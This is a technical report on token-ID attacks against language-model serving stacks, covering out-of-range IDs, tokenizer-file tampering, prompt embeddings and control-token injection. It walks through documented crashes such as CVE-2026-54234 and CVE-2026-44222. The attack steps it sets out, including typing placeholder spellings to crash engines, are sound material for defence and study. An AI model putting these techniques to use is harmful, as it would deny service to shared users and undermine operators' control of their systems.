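The fault was in speculative decoding, which speeds up generation by having a small, fast drafter propose several tokens that the main model checks together. A rejection sampler keeps the proposals that pass and draws a replacement when it rejects one. vLLM's documentation calls this replacement a recovered token. For Qwen3, a recovered token's ID should always be between 0 and 151,935.

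OSV's advisory includes a trace of what happened instead:

1. Several requests ran at the same time with speculative decoding on, and the client cancelled some of them.
2. The rejection sampler produced 151936 as a recovered token. This number equals V, so it is one more than the last valid ID.
3. The list of sampled tokens for one request now read 151936, −1, −1 and so on. The −1 entries only filled unused places and did no harm.
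4. The code that prepares the next token took 151936 from the first place, recognised it as outside the vocabulary, and replaced it with −1.
5. The drafter copied this −1 into the input for its next pass.
6. The embedding lookup received −1 as a token ID, and a GPU assertion stopped the worker process.

The error usually appeared after the lookup, in the code for the model's attention layers. GPU operations run in the background while the main program continues, which may explain the delay.

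In step 4, vLLM detected the invalid ID but replaced it with −1, which is also invalid. The −1 was a filler meaning "no token here", but later code read it as a token. Unicode guards against this kind of confusion by permanently reserving 66 code points, called noncharacters, which programs may use internally as markers because no character will ever have those numbers. Token IDs have no shared reserve of this kind, so each engine uses its own filler and has to keep it out of the lookup.

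According to *CVE-2026-54234 Detail* in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), a remote client could trigger the crash through vLLM's public gRPC interface, which lets programs call each other over a network. The crash ended other clients' requests and blocked new ones until someone restarted the worker. According to OSV, an attacker could repeat the requests to keep the service down. The severity score of 7.5 out of 10 is based only on lost availability, with no recorded effect on the confidentiality or integrity of data.

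*CVE-2026-54234*, a summary by the security company Wiz, dates the fix to 10 June 2026 and the public disclosure to 6 July. Version 0.24.0 contains the fix. OSV lists versions 0.17.1 to 0.23.0 as affected, while NVD describes all versions before 0.24.0 as vulnerable. The person who reported the fault had confirmed it only on 0.17.1.

OSV attributes the crash to the way speculative decoding handled its internal state and explicitly rules out a bad token ID from a client. NVD files the flaw under improper input validation, which could suggest otherwise. vLLM's separate check on the token IDs in a prompt could not have prevented the crash, because the requests contained no invalid ID. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-54234*, an analysis by another security company, says the engine lacked a check to stop the recovered token from becoming the request's next token when it was equal to V.

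The incident therefore shows that an engine can create out-of-range IDs after a request has passed every check, but it is poor evidence that a caller can send them. Separately, ordinary text can crash a server if it encodes to placeholder tokens.

### Negative IDs in ONNX Runtime

Token IDs also serve as indices outside the embedding table. At each step, a model scores every possible next token, and software may adjust these scores before picking one. ONNX Runtime's *Validate token_id bounds in NGramRepeatBlock to prevent OOB write* fixes a component that adjusts scores to block repeated phrases. The component took token IDs from the input and used them directly as positions in the list of scores.

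The CPU version checked that an ID was below the vocabulary size but not that it was at least zero. The GPU version checked neither bound. If each score takes four bytes, ID −1 refers to the four bytes before the list, and ID −1,000 to a location 4,000 bytes before it. The component wrote to that location, which is more dangerous than reading from it because a write can damage data that other parts of the program rely on. ONNX Runtime's developers say this could cause heap corruption (damage to the program's working memory) or a crash.

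The repaired CPU version accepts only IDs from 0 to one less than the vocabulary size and returns an ordinary error for anything else. On the GPU, the developers added an assertion and a separate guard that skips the invalid write. The guard protects release builds, where assertions may be off. The two new tests, one with a negative ID and one with an ID that is too large, run only on the CPU because a failed assertion could corrupt the GPU's state for later tests.

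The developers attribute the attack to a crafted model that contains negative token IDs. If so, an attacker would have to get an operator to load a malicious model file, which is much harder than sending a prompt. The software around ONNX Runtime would determine whether a caller could reach the same code with a negative ID in a request.

In the vLLM and ONNX Runtime cases, out-of-range IDs led to crashes and memory errors, but they did not give the model an instruction. An instruction would require vectors that are meaningful to the model, and an out-of-range ID has no vector of its own. Zero vectors are all identical, so a series of them can't represent different words. A read outside the table could return other numbers, but the attacker would also need to control what was stored there.

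Software that counts negative indices from the end of the table would be an exception. ID −k would then fetch row V − k, so every valid row would also have a negative ID, and a list of negative integers could produce the same vectors as an ordinary sentence. This would work only if the serving stack accepted negative IDs and passed them unchanged to the lookup. PyTorch's embedding layer rejects negative IDs, and none of the incidents described here happened this way.

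## Who can put token IDs into a request without sending text?

To use a padding row, a negative integer or a non-canonical sequence against a model, an attacker must get integers into the serving stack below the tokenizer. Most people who send input to a language model can send only text, but some positions in or around the stack let an attacker send token IDs directly.

### Four positions

| Attacker's position | What the attacker supplies | Who or what picks the token IDs |
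|---|---|---|
| User of a text-only chat API | text | the operator's tokenizer |
| Caller of an endpoint that accepts ID arrays | integers | the caller |
| Third party whose web page or document the model reads | text | the operator's tokenizer |
| Someone who controls a component between tokenizer and engine | changes to the IDs on their way to the model | the attacker |

A chat user can't choose token IDs directly, because the tokenizer determines them from the typed text. If the user types "200006", the tokenizer produces ordinary digit tokens, not the gpt-oss control token with that ID. Typing a control token's spelling may produce its ID, depending on how the operator has set up the tokenizer.

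Some requests carry token IDs outside the prompt. OpenAI's *Create completion* reference page describes logit_bias, a setting that assigns token IDs values from −100 to 100. The completions endpoint adds each value to the token's score before the model picks its next token, so 100 should force the token and −100 should ban it. SGLang, an open-source inference engine, lets callers supply a small program that always picks a given ID, even in a chat request, if the operator has enabled the feature. These settings act on the output, but output tokens become part of the model's context as it continues, so a forced ID enters the context after a filter that checks only the prompt has finished. This method is clumsier than sending a list of IDs. With logit_bias, for example, the same values apply at every step, which makes it hard to dictate a sequence.

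Even software built around token IDs normally limits third parties, the usual source of prompt injections, to text. LMSYS's *No Token Left Behind* (2026) describes Miles, a framework for training agents that stores the model's own output as IDs and never converts it back to text for the next turn. Tool output still arrives as text. When a tool returns a list of files, Miles fills in the chat template with and without the new message, encodes the difference between the two strings and appends the resulting IDs. An attacker's web page fetched by a tool would go through the same encoder.

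The third party could instead put text in a web page that tells an agent with network access to send an array of token IDs to another model. But the agent would obey only if the injection had already succeeded as text. The IDs would then help the third party only if the second model had better protection than the first, or access to something the first couldn't reach.

A caller who can submit token IDs can choose them freely, but the request often contains no one else's instructions to attack. On a plain completions endpoint, the caller writes the entire prompt, including any system message. By Damianakis and Psounis's definition, such a caller can attempt a jailbreak but not a prompt injection, unless the request also contains the operator's instructions. This can happen when the operator's software joins its own IDs to a list from the user.

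An application can also accidentally let its users send token IDs. Suppose a website copies whatever a visitor submits into the prompt field of a completions request. That field accepts a string or an array of numbers, so a visitor could submit an array of token IDs instead of text unless the website checks the data type.

The last position is the most powerful. Someone who controls a program that routes requests or stores a conversation's IDs between turns could replace IDs after a text filter has approved the text. They could probably also read other people's prompts and rewrite the model's answers, so they may have little need for unusual tokens. Under vLLM's security guidance, operators should open internal communication ports only to trusted hosts and never to the public internet.

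### Interfaces that accept IDs

A developer with an ordinary API key could once send token IDs to OpenAI's models through the completions endpoint, which takes a prompt as a string, an array of strings, an array of tokens, or an array of token arrays. The models documented for that endpoint no longer seem to accept requests. Its reference page names only gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, davinci-002 and babbage-002. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gave all three a shutdown date of 28 September 2026, and a later version of OpenAI's list no longer includes them among upcoming retirements. OpenAI had already labelled the completions interface "legacy" in July 2023, when it had no plans to release new models on it publicly.

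Other companies copied the format and still offer it for models they choose. Fireworks AI's *POST /completions* accepts an array of integers so that customers can pass a prompt they have already tokenized. Cerebras lists the same four prompt forms as OpenAI. Sail Research has a separate parameter for token IDs, and its server skips the chat template and tokenizer and passes the integers to the model unchanged. All three are hosted services, so the intended callers include customers as well as the company's own engineers.

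Operators can't assume that an "OpenAI-compatible" server accepts token IDs, though. OpenVINO's *OpenAI API completions endpoint* lists all four forms but adds that the server supports only a single string.

Tinker, a service from Thinking Machines, is designed around token IDs. Customers write a training program on their own computers, and Tinker runs the heavy computation on remote GPUs. In *Hello Tinker*, the customer's program encodes a sentence into ten IDs, sends them, and decodes the IDs that come back. Tinker's *API Reference* describes a function that turns any list of integers into a prompt. Customers need an API key and can use models including gpt-oss-120b and Kimi-K2.6. They can also retrain the models, which is a more direct way to change a model's behaviour than looking for tokens that confuse it.

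Operators who run models themselves have several engines to choose from, all with some way to submit IDs:

- **vLLM** has a completions endpoint in OpenAI's format, which takes arrays of IDs, and a separate endpoint for token generation. The sample program in vLLM's *Token Generation Client* loads a Qwen3 tokenizer itself and connects to a server on the same machine.
- **SGLang** has a low-level endpoint that accepts text, token IDs or vectors. SGLang directs developers who want automatic chat templates to its OpenAI-compatible interface instead.
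- **llama.cpp**, which can run models on personal computers, accepts an array that mixes strings and token IDs.
- **TensorRT-LLM**, NVIDIA's engine, receives IDs from a separate tokenizing component when it runs behind NVIDIA's Triton server in the older layout.

jxy (2023) contributed llama.cpp's mixed array so that the program building the request could insert Llama 2's start and end markers as numbers, and the server wouldn't need to search the text for the spellings of control tokens. An ID interface can therefore make a stack safer if only trusted software can use it, because the operator supplies the markers as integers and treats everything from users as plain text.

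In Triton's older layout, NVIDIA's *Model Configuration* describes separate models for preprocessing (which includes the tokenizer), the engine, and postprocessing. The engine takes its prompt as 32-bit integers, while another component that coordinates the process takes text. The address of a Triton request includes the model's name, so a client who can reach the whole server could in principle send token IDs directly to the engine, bypassing the tokenizer and any filter the operator had placed beside it.

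NVIDIA's *Deploying an LLM with Triton and TRT-LLM* calls that layout deprecated and says it is being removed. The newer example sends text. But TensorRT-LLM's own server also has a mode that accepts token IDs from an external router, a program that distributes requests among servers.

Most of these low-level interfaces are meant for the operator's software, but the access controls don't always restrict them to it. vLLM's API key covers addresses that begin with /v1, /v2, /inference or /cohere. The chat endpoint is under /v1 and the token-generation endpoint is under /inference, so a client with the key for one can use the other. An operator who wants to offer only text chat has to block requests to every other endpoint, including the completions endpoint under /v1, before they reach vLLM.

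### Why training agents needs exact token IDs

Reinforcement learning is increasing demand for these interfaces. In this training, a model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and a trainer adjusts the model to make the tokens in successful attempts more likely. To do this, the trainer needs the exact IDs the model generated.

Text does not preserve token IDs. A model picks one token at a time and can produce a non-canonical sequence without an attacker. In an example from vLLM's October 2025 post *No More Retokenization Drift*, a model writes "HAVING" as "H" and "AVING". If the training software saves the text and encodes it later, it gets "HAV" and "ING". The text is the same, but the trainer rewards or penalises two tokens that the model never chose. vLLM's developers and the team behind Agent Lightning, a Microsoft Research project for training agents, call this retokenization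 drift.

The damage also affects the tokens that follow. Let π(xₜ | x) be the probability that the model assigns to token xₜ after the sequence x. If the model generated xₜ after a slightly different sequence x̃, its probability was π(xₜ | x̃). LMSYS points out that the two values can differ dramatically even when the trainer and the inference engine use identical weights, and that the mismatch can destabilise training.

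Agents make the problem worse because each attempt involves many calls to the model. Between calls, software often parses a tool request into a structured object, then writes it back out as text. In one of LMSYS's examples, a compact tool request comes back with an extra space after every colon and comma, which changes its token IDs. According to vLLM, some parsers even correct faulty JSON, the data format used for such requests, so the model's mistake never reaches the trainer and training can't correct it. Chat templates are another cause. The Qwen3 and Kimi K2 templates remove the model's earlier reasoning whenever a new user message arrives, and some agent software inserts such messages in the middle of a task.

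One solution is to return the IDs. Since version 0.10.2, vLLM's chat and completions endpoints can do this for both the prompt and the response if the caller asks. The request can still be text. Agent Lightning treats each call as a separate training example and needs only the returned IDs, so this solution gives callers no new way to put IDs into a prompt. Microsoft's documentation for Agent Lightning says that OpenAI's public API returns token probabilities but not IDs.

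Training on each call separately is expensive, because later prompts repeat everything that came before. If a task has n turns and each adds L tokens, the separate examples contain

L + 2L + … + nL = L × n(n + 1)/2

tokens in total. One continuous sequence contains only nL, which is smaller by a factor of (n + 1)/2. LMSYS gives 30 to 50 turns as typical for software-engineering tasks, so under these simple assumptions the factor is between 15.5 and 25.5. LMSYS describes the saving in compute as an order of magnitude.

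The turns can form one sequence only if each prompt begins with exactly the tokens of the previous prompt and response. LMSYS calls this principle token-in-token-out. To maintain it, Miles keeps a list of IDs for each task and appends new ones. Encoding the text again might change the IDs, so the engine needs an interface that accepts the saved IDs directly.

Several projects support exact token IDs. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, has a vLLM add-on that captures them for training, and NVIDIA describes the same re-encoding problem in its training software. Miles supports models from the Qwen, GLM, Kimi, Nemotron, MiniMax and DeepSeek families. These projects show interest among people who train agents, but they aren't evidence that many public chat services let users submit IDs. vLLM's developers observe that most agents still rely on text interfaces and can't tokenize text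 themselves.

The main complication for an operator is that legitimate training software submits non-canonical sequences, so an endpoint that rejected every non-canonical prompt would also reject legitimate training data. The training software Miles, for example, has a program that compares its saved IDs with a fresh encoding of the conversation and is designed to ignore differences that decode to the same text.

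Token-in-token-out also preserves any non-canonical sequences in the model's own replies, because the service stores the token IDs. A chat service that stores conversations as text loses these sequences when it encodes the earlier replies again on each turn. A third party might get the model to write a particular sentence, but would not directly control which token IDs the model generates for it.

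### Changing the tokenizer file

An attacker can also leave the request as text and change how the tokenizer translates it. NVIDIA's *Secure LLM Tokenizers to Maintain Application Integrity* demonstrates this with BERT, an older language model whose tokenizer gives each word in the example a single ID. The sentence is "deny all unauthorized users". Normally "deny" becomes 9772, and "allow" has the ID 3499. NVIDIA's security researchers changed the entry for "deny" to 3499 in the tokenizer's JSON file:

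| | Token IDs for "deny all unauthorized users" |
|---|---|
| original file | 101, **9772**, 2035, 24641, 5198, 102 |
| altered file | 101, **3499**, 2035, 24641, 5198, 102 |

The model's weights are unchanged, so it still treats 3499 as "allow" and receives the opposite of what the user wrote. No text now produces 9772. "Deny" and "allow" share 3499, and which of them it decodes to is undefined. The attacker may be able to arrange the entries so that decoding returns the user's original wording, which would make the change harder to notice. With the same access, the attacker can also alter the output, so that the model gives the right answer but the tokenizer prints the wrong word.

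The attacker needs write access to the tokenizer file, to the folder where a computer keeps its copy, or to the online repository it came from. According to NVIDIA, an attacker could alter the file while someone builds a software container, add a script that runs when a Jupyter notebook starts, or point the software to a different folder. The file is plain text, so it is much easier to edit than the model's weights. One tokenizer may also serve hundreds of models derived from the same original.

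Someone who can edit the operator's tokenizer file can make it possible for people who send only text to insert chosen token IDs. The file can map a string to any integer, so an attacker could map an innocuous word to the ID of a control token or a padding row. Anyone who knew the word could then put it in a web page, and the altered tokenizer would convert it to the chosen ID. NVIDIA's researchers describe the technique as one step in a longer attack and do not report a case in which someone used it.

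### Sending vectors instead of IDs

Some interfaces also let a caller bypass the embedding table by sending the vectors it would normally supply, which vLLM calls prompt embeddings. vLLM's *Prompt Embedding Inputs* specifies an array with one row per token position, with each row the same length as the model's embedding vectors. SGLang's low-level endpoint accepts vectors too, and the older TensorRT-LLM layout has an input for an additional table of prompt vectors.

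A prompt embedding doesn't have to match any row of the model's table, so most possible embeddings have no token ID and no text to decode. An embedding of 1,024 two-byte numbers has 16,384 bits, while a token ID from Qwen3's table needs only 18. Not every bit pattern is a usable vector, but there are still far more usable vectors than token IDs.

vLLM accepts prompt embeddings through both its completions and its chat endpoints. On the completions endpoint, the caller has to include everything the model expects, such as the system prompt and role markers, in the vectors. On the chat endpoint, the caller can place vectors before or after text within any message, and vLLM adds the chat template around them. In vLLM's example, a user message begins with vectors and continues with the text "Summarize the above." Only the second part is readable.

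The feature is off by default. vLLM's developers warn operators: "Only enable this flag for trusted users!" Their stated reason is that vectors of the wrong shape may crash the engine. They do not mention text filters, but the restriction would also keep untrusted users from sending a prompt with no text.

Prompt embeddings have caused a serious vulnerability in vLLM, CVE-2025-62164. It involved sparse tensors, which save space by storing only selected values and their positions in a larger array. Software uses those positions as indices when it rebuilds the array, so an invalid position can point outside the array's memory, much like an out-of-range token ID. PyTorch has disabled its checks on these positions by default since about version 2.0 to save time, and vLLM did not add its own.

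vLLM's first fix only switched prompt embeddings off by default. OSV's *GHSA-mcmc-2m55-j8jj* (2026), a follow-up advisory, explains that anyone who switched them on was still open to denial-of-service attacks. Version 0.13.0 addressed the cause by checking that the positions are valid, non-negative and within bounds. OSV lists versions 0.10.2 to 0.12.0 as affected.

The advisory's severity score is 8.8 out of 10, with high ratings for potential impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability, although it describes only denial of service. Like the reports on out-of-range IDs, it doesn't describe any instruction reaching the model. The score is based on an attacker who has network access to the server and low privileges. An ordinary customer with an API key could fit that description, so an operator who enables prompt embeddings needs to trust the sender of a request as well as the network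 it came from.

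## When does ordinary text turn into control-token IDs?

An attacker who can send only text may still be able to put a control token's ID into a prompt. If the tokenizer converts the spelling of a control token into its ID wherever the spelling occurs, the attacker only has to type it. A web page containing the spelling can have the same effect if an agent fetches the page and the operator's software encodes its text the same way.

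### One spelling, two settings

Willison (2024) demonstrates the effect in *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, using Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct, a small chat model from Microsoft. The model has a control token that opens the assistant's turn. Willison ran the text spelling of this token through the model's tokenizer in Hugging Face's Transformers library, first with the default settings and then with one option changed.

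| Option split_special_tokens | Token IDs for the same string |
|---|---|
| off (default) | 32001 |
| on | 529, 29989, 465, 22137, 29989, 29958 |

With the option off, the model receives the marker itself. Turning it on makes the tokenizer split the marker's spelling into ordinary pieces, so the model receives characters that only look like the marker. ID 29989 appears twice in the split because the spelling has a vertical bar on each side of the word "assistant".

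ID 32001 is therefore reachable from text under the default setting but not with the option on. Under the default setting, the sequence of six IDs is non-canonical because it decodes to text that the tokenizer encodes as 32001, so only a caller who submits integers can send it. With the option on, the tokenizer encodes that text as the six IDs, which makes the sequence canonical.

A text filter placed before the tokenizer receives the same characters under both settings. Those characters include the marker's spelling, so a filter that checks for it can block the marker.

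### The comparison with SQL injection

Willison was commenting on a post by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens* compares the tokenizers' behaviour to SQL injection, a well-known flaw in database software. The flaw arises when a program builds a database command by pasting a visitor's input into a string. If the input contains the punctuation that ends a piece of data, the database parses the rest as part of the command, and the visitor can, for example, delete a table. The standard remedy is to send the command and the data separately, so that the database never parses the data as a command.

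A tokenizer that parses control tokens in user text has the same flaw. It receives the template's markers and the user's message as characters, so it produces the same ID for a marker whether the template or the user supplied it. Karpathy's remedy resembles the one for databases. He wants programs to add control tokens through separate code, and encoding functions to stop parsing their spellings.

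The comparison fits this flaw better than it fits prompt injection as a whole. A tokenizer follows fixed rules, so an operator can stop user text from producing control IDs by changing how it is encoded. No tokenizer setting can stop a model from following an instruction in ordinary words, or from treating text as another role's because it imitates that role's style well.

Karpathy's example used the Llama 3 tokenizer with Hugging Face's defaults. The tokenizer put a beginning-of-text marker, ID 128000, at the front of the sequence and replaced the spelling of the end-of-text marker in the input with ID 128001. The option add_special_tokens controls whether the tokenizer adds markers of its own, and split_special_tokens controls whether it treats marker spellings in the input as ordinary text. Karpathy finds the names confusing and recommends turning add_special_tokens off and split_special_tokens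 on. A programmer who only turns off add_special_tokens might assume that the output will contain no control tokens, but the tokenizer will still convert any marker spelling that a user types.

Karpathy guessed, without giving a count, that around half of the code in use has bugs related to this problem. He also noticed that ChatGPT couldn't repeat the spelling of the end-of-document marker, and he suspected that the service at best deleted the string. Deletion keeps the control ID out of the prompt, but it also changes what the user wrote, which matters to someone asking about tokenizers.

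### Defaults in common libraries

Hugging Face added the split_special_tokens option in version 4.32.0 of Transformers, in August 2023, but few developers seem to use it. Ding, Xu and colleagues estimated in *Token Injection*, presented at the security conference Black Hat Europe 2025, that roughly 0% of open models have this protection. Their slides don't give the number of models behind that estimate.

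A note in Chinese on one slide adds that inference frameworks fail to start when the option is on. This may be because the software fills in the template as text and then encodes the whole string in one pass, so the same setting applies to the operator's markers and the user's words. Turning parsing off would then split the markers that the model needs. To keep those markers intact with parsing off for the user's text, the software has to encode that text separately and insert the control tokens itself.

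Willison thought Hugging Face's chat-template function should handle this correctly, but he wanted confirmation. A chat interface does not guarantee correct handling. In the attack described below, Ding and Xu sent text through vLLM's chat endpoint, which applies the model's template, and the typed spelling of a control token still became a control ID.

In OpenAI's tiktoken, the encode_ordinary function treats a marker's spelling as plain text, and Karpathy recommends always using it. The library's general encoding function can produce control IDs, but only for markers that the calling program has allowed.

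The corresponding option in llama.cpp is parse_special. It works the opposite way from split_special_tokens, so turning it on enables parsing. LlamaCppEx, a library for using llama.cpp from the Elixir programming language, turns it on by default. Other programs built on llama.cpp can set their own default, so LlamaCppEx's default doesn't show how a given llama.cpp server behaves.

| Library | Option or function | A typed marker becomes |
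|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face Transformers | split_special_tokens off (default) | its control ID |
| Hugging Face Transformers | split_special_tokens on | ordinary IDs |
| tiktoken | encode_ordinary | ordinary IDs |
| tiktoken | general function, marker allowed | its control ID |
| LlamaCppEx | parse_special on (default) | its control ID |
| LlamaCppEx | parse_special off | ordinary IDs |

Serving software or a model's configuration files can override a library's default. Karpathy advises looking at the actual tokens and testing the code. An operator can do this by sending a marker's spelling through the same path as a user's message and checking the resulting token IDs.

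### Placeholder tokens with no image attached

A forged turn marker acts on the model, but some control tokens also act on the software that runs it. Pengyu Ding, a doctoral student at Huazhong University of Science and Technology, and Ziteng Xu, a security engineer at Ant Group, studied these tokens. They define a token injection attack as putting reserved control tokens into the input to manipulate the inference engine's internal state.

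The main examples use placeholder tokens. A model that accepts images, such as Qwen2.5-VL, receives each image as a series of vectors, and a placeholder in the prompt marks where those vectors belong. The engine must also number the vectors' positions, using a list that records each attached item's extent in time, height and width.

In vLLM, the attack worked as follows:

1. The sender submitted a chat message that contained only text, including the spelling of a video placeholder.
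2. The tokenizer converted the spelling to the placeholder's ID.
3. vLLM counted the video placeholders among the token IDs and found one.
4. It tried to read the dimensions of the first video, but the list was empty because the request had no video.
5. The failed read raised an error that no other code handled, and the engine crashed.

vLLM reads one list entry for each placeholder it counts, but the list has only one entry for each media item in the request. These numbers are equal in a normal request. A typed placeholder raises the placeholder count without adding a media item, so the code reads past the end of the list. If the request has no media, the list is empty and the first read fails.

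All the token IDs in such a request are valid, so a check for out-of-range IDs would let it through.

Ding and Xu describe similar failures in two other engines:

| Engine | Model | Requests needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM | Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct | 1 | engine crash |
| TensorRT-LLM | Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct | 2 | corrupted state, then a GPU worker crash |
| Ollama | Gemma 3 | 1 | engine crash after an invalid memory access |

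TensorRT-LLM also counted the placeholders and then looked up media data that didn't exist. The first request left the engine's records inconsistent. One error in the slides comes from a check that the engine is still reading a prompt when it moves on to the prompt's next part. The second request crashed the GPU worker. A monitoring system that checked only the last request before the crash could therefore miss the one that caused the damage.

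Ollama, a program for running models locally, crashed when it tried to access memory outside the permitted range. This kind of fault can be more serious than vLLM's error because some invalid memory accesses let an attacker read or change data. Ding and Xu suggest that further exploitation may be possible, but their Ollama example shows only a crash.

The attack also affected commercial services. Black Hat's conference abstract *Token Injection* (2025) names NVIDIA NIM, Google Vertex AI, Azure AI Foundry, Hugging Face, Meta AI and OpenRouter, and adds SGLang, MLX and Hugging Face's TGI to the list of engines. Ding and colleagues report that in some cases the whole engine crashed, while in others only the sender lost service. According to their slides, one instance can serve hundreds of users, so an engine crash can interrupt many conversations at once.

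According to the abstract, token injection can also manipulate a model's output by interrupting a chat or polluting its context. All three case studies in the slides end in crashes, so they are much stronger evidence of denial of service than of control over what a model writes.

### A search for leaks between users

Ding and colleagues then looked for more serious bugs that would let control tokens expose or alter another user's conversation. They used a fuzzer, a program that sends many varied inputs and checks for unexpected results, and it found none.

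That result is evidence against an easy attack of this kind, since the researchers had every reason to report one if they had found it. But their fuzzer was black-box. It tested the systems from outside, so it could detect a leak only if the leak had a visible effect, such as a stranger's text in a response. It could easily miss a fault that needs a particular combination of simultaneous requests. Ding and colleagues call for in-depth research.

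### How vendors responded

Ding and colleagues reported their findings in July and August 2025. By the time of the talk, they listed the problem as fixed at vLLM, Google, NVIDIA and Microsoft, but had received no response about SGLang, TensorRT-LLM, TGI or Ollama. NVIDIA appears in both groups because they listed it as a platform company and listed its open-source engine, TensorRT-LLM, separately.

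MLX's maintainers replied that the problem was not a vulnerability. Meta classified it as "Self-Dos", which presumably means that senders can interrupt only their own service. That classification is reasonable if each failure stays within one user's session, but not if a failure stops a shared engine for everyone.

### CVE-2026-44222

The vLLM flaw later received the number CVE-2026-44222. OSV's *vLLM Vulnerable to Remote DoS via Special-Token Placeholders* (2026) credits Ding and Xu and describes the same error, an unchecked read from an empty list of image or video dimensions. The reporters reproduced it on vLLM 0.10.0. OSV lists versions 0.6.1 to 0.19.1 as affected and 0.20.0 as the first fixed version.

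Those version numbers don't match the vendor responses in the slides, which list vLLM as already fixed in 2025. The slides demonstrate the crash with a video placeholder, while the advisory uses an image placeholder, so an earlier fix may have covered only part of the problem. Operators should follow the advisory and treat every version before 0.20.0 as vulnerable, at least when serving a model that accepts images or video.

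One request is enough to trigger the fault, but the damage depends on the deployment. The request may only produce an internal server error for its sender. In some deployments, according to OSV, the worker process exits and capacity stays reduced until someone restarts it by hand.

The flaw's severity score is 6.5 out of 10. The official record, MITRE's *vLLM* (2026), lists a high impact on availability and none on confidentiality or integrity. MITRE is the American non-profit that maintains the public CVE list of software vulnerabilities. Red Hat's *vLLM* (2026), an entry in the Linux company's bug tracker, gives the flaw high priority.

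The score is for an attacker with low privileges, such as an ordinary account, but OSV's text describes the attack as unauthenticated. Both can be accurate, because some operators require an API key and others leave their server open. The same formula gives 7.5 for an attacker with no privileges.

Typed text could cause this crash only if the tokenizer converted a user's characters into a control ID and the engine used its count of placeholders without comparing it with the attachments. Fixing either flaw would block the typed attack. However, a bounds check in the engine would still let users type other control tokens, such as the marker for an assistant turn, and a caller could still submit the placeholder's ID as an integer if the only fix were to turn off control-token parsing for user text.

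### The proposal for a weakness category

MITRE also maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of the types of flaw behind the individual product vulnerabilities that CVE numbers identify. A proposal from 11 December 2025 would have added an entry called "Improper Neutralization of Reserved Special Tokens in AI Instruction Streams".

Version 4.20 of the catalogue, released on 30 April 2026, has no such entry in MITRE's list for AI products, *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*. The list includes only four weaknesses specific to AI, which concern manipulated inputs to recognition systems, unchecked model output, prompt injection and unsafe model settings.

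MITRE released the next major version, 5.0, on 28 October 2026 with 16 new weaknesses, according to *CWE Version 5.0 and Schema 8.0 Now Available!* (2026). If one of them were a subtype of prompt injection or belonged to the AI-specific group, the existing entry for prompt injection or for the group would list a new relationship. MITRE's comparison of the two versions shows no such change in either entry. It does show changed relationships in the broader group for improper neutralization, which covers failures to make special characters in input harmless. The proposal therefore doesn't seem to have produced a new AI-specific category, though MITRE could have placed a related entry elsewhere in the catalogue.

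MITRE's *CWE-1427*, the existing entry for prompt injection, mentions special characters and tags as ways to get around a model's instructions, and advises developers to keep markup tags and other LLM-specific syntax out of user input. That description covers a forged turn marker but not a placeholder that crashes the engine, because CWE-1427 concerns a model that fails to distinguish user input from the developer's directives, and the crash happens before the model can respond.

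MITRE's record for CVE-2026-44222 instead uses CWE-129, improper validation of an array index. That accurately describes the engine's mistake, which a programmer could also make in software unrelated to AI. But it leaves out the tokenizer's part in the attack, so someone searching vulnerability records for CWE-1427 to find control-token flaws would miss this one.

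## What does a model do with input that no text would have produced?

A placeholder crash stops the engine before the model produces anything. To make the model follow an instruction, an attacker needs token IDs that reach the model and select vectors whose meaning it learned in training. An ID's usefulness to an attacker therefore depends largely on how often it appeared in the training data, and in what context.

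Padding rows never appeared in the training data, unless a developer later assigned them a use. Some unreachable vocabulary entries were also absent, while others were common. Control tokens appeared in every conversation used for chat training. Non-canonical sequences usually consist of familiar tokens in an order the model has rarely or never seen. This suggests that padding rows would carry an instruction badly, while control tokens and words respelled as non-canonical sequences would carry one well.

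### What training does to an unused row

Training changes a model in many small steps. At each step, the software calculates how the model's error would respond to a small change in each of its numbers. This quantity is the gradient, and the software moves each number in the direction that reduces the error. For the input row of a token ID x, the calculation is

gradient for row x = sum of the gradients at every position where x occurs

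If x never occurs in the training data, the sum has no terms, so the error never causes the software to change the row. At the end of training, the row holds no information about any word.

The row may still shrink, because many developers use weight decay, which pulls every number slightly towards zero at each step. With a learning rate η and a decay setting λ, each step multiplies an unused row by 1 − ηλ. If η is 0.0003 and λ is 0.1, a step removes 0.003% of the vector's length, and about 5% of the original length remains after 100,000 steps. This explains why Land and Bartolo could use vector length to look for under-trained tokens. If a developer exempts the embedding table from weight decay, an unused row keeps its random starting values.

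Some models use the same table for input and output, and in these models training changes unused rows too. To predict the next token, the model scores each row against its internal state h and turns the scores into probabilities. When token x is not the correct next token, a basic training step changes its row by −η × pₓ × h, where η is the learning rate and pₓ is the probability the model gave to x. A padding row is never the correct answer, so every step pushes it away from h. The pushes are similar for all padding rows, so these rows drift in a similar direction.

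An attacker can't spell out words with padding rows like these, and rows that resemble each other can't serve as distinct signals either. The rows may still disturb the model. Many current models rescale each vector to a standard size before a layer uses it, so a very short vector can have more effect than its length suggests. There is little direct evidence about padding rows, because tests for defective tokens usually ask a model to repeat a string, and a padding row has no string to repeat.

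Unreachable vocabulary entries vary more in whether they were trained. Command R's emoji tokens were untrained, while many of OLMo's whitespace tokens had been trained. An operator can't conclude that a model has learned nothing about an entry just because the current tokenizer never emits it.

It is harder to predict what a model does with sequences that contain invalid bytes. The token for the first two bytes of अ has a trained vector because it occurs whenever someone writes that letter. Text in any language that uses such tokens trains the model on them, but only in valid combinations. An invalid combination might therefore suggest part of a character, but it has no established meaning as a whole.

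### What glitch tokens do to a model

Researchers have come closest to measuring the effect of poorly trained embedding rows by studying glitch tokens, which models mishandle in simple tests such as repeating the token. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024) found that the embeddings of these tokens tend to cluster, as we would expect if rarely used rows shrink or drift in similar ways.

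*GlitchMiner* (2024) used entropy to measure how uncertain models are about the next token after a glitch token. Entropy is H = −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each possible next token. It is zero if one token has all the probability, and greatest if every token is equally likely. Across the models in the study, average entropy was higher for glitch tokens than for normal ones. This counts against glitch tokens as a way to send instructions, because an attacker who wants a particular action needs a predictable response.

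In its review of earlier work, *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that glitch tokens cause significant deviations beyond the embedding table, in a model's attention patterns and in the activity of its middle layers.

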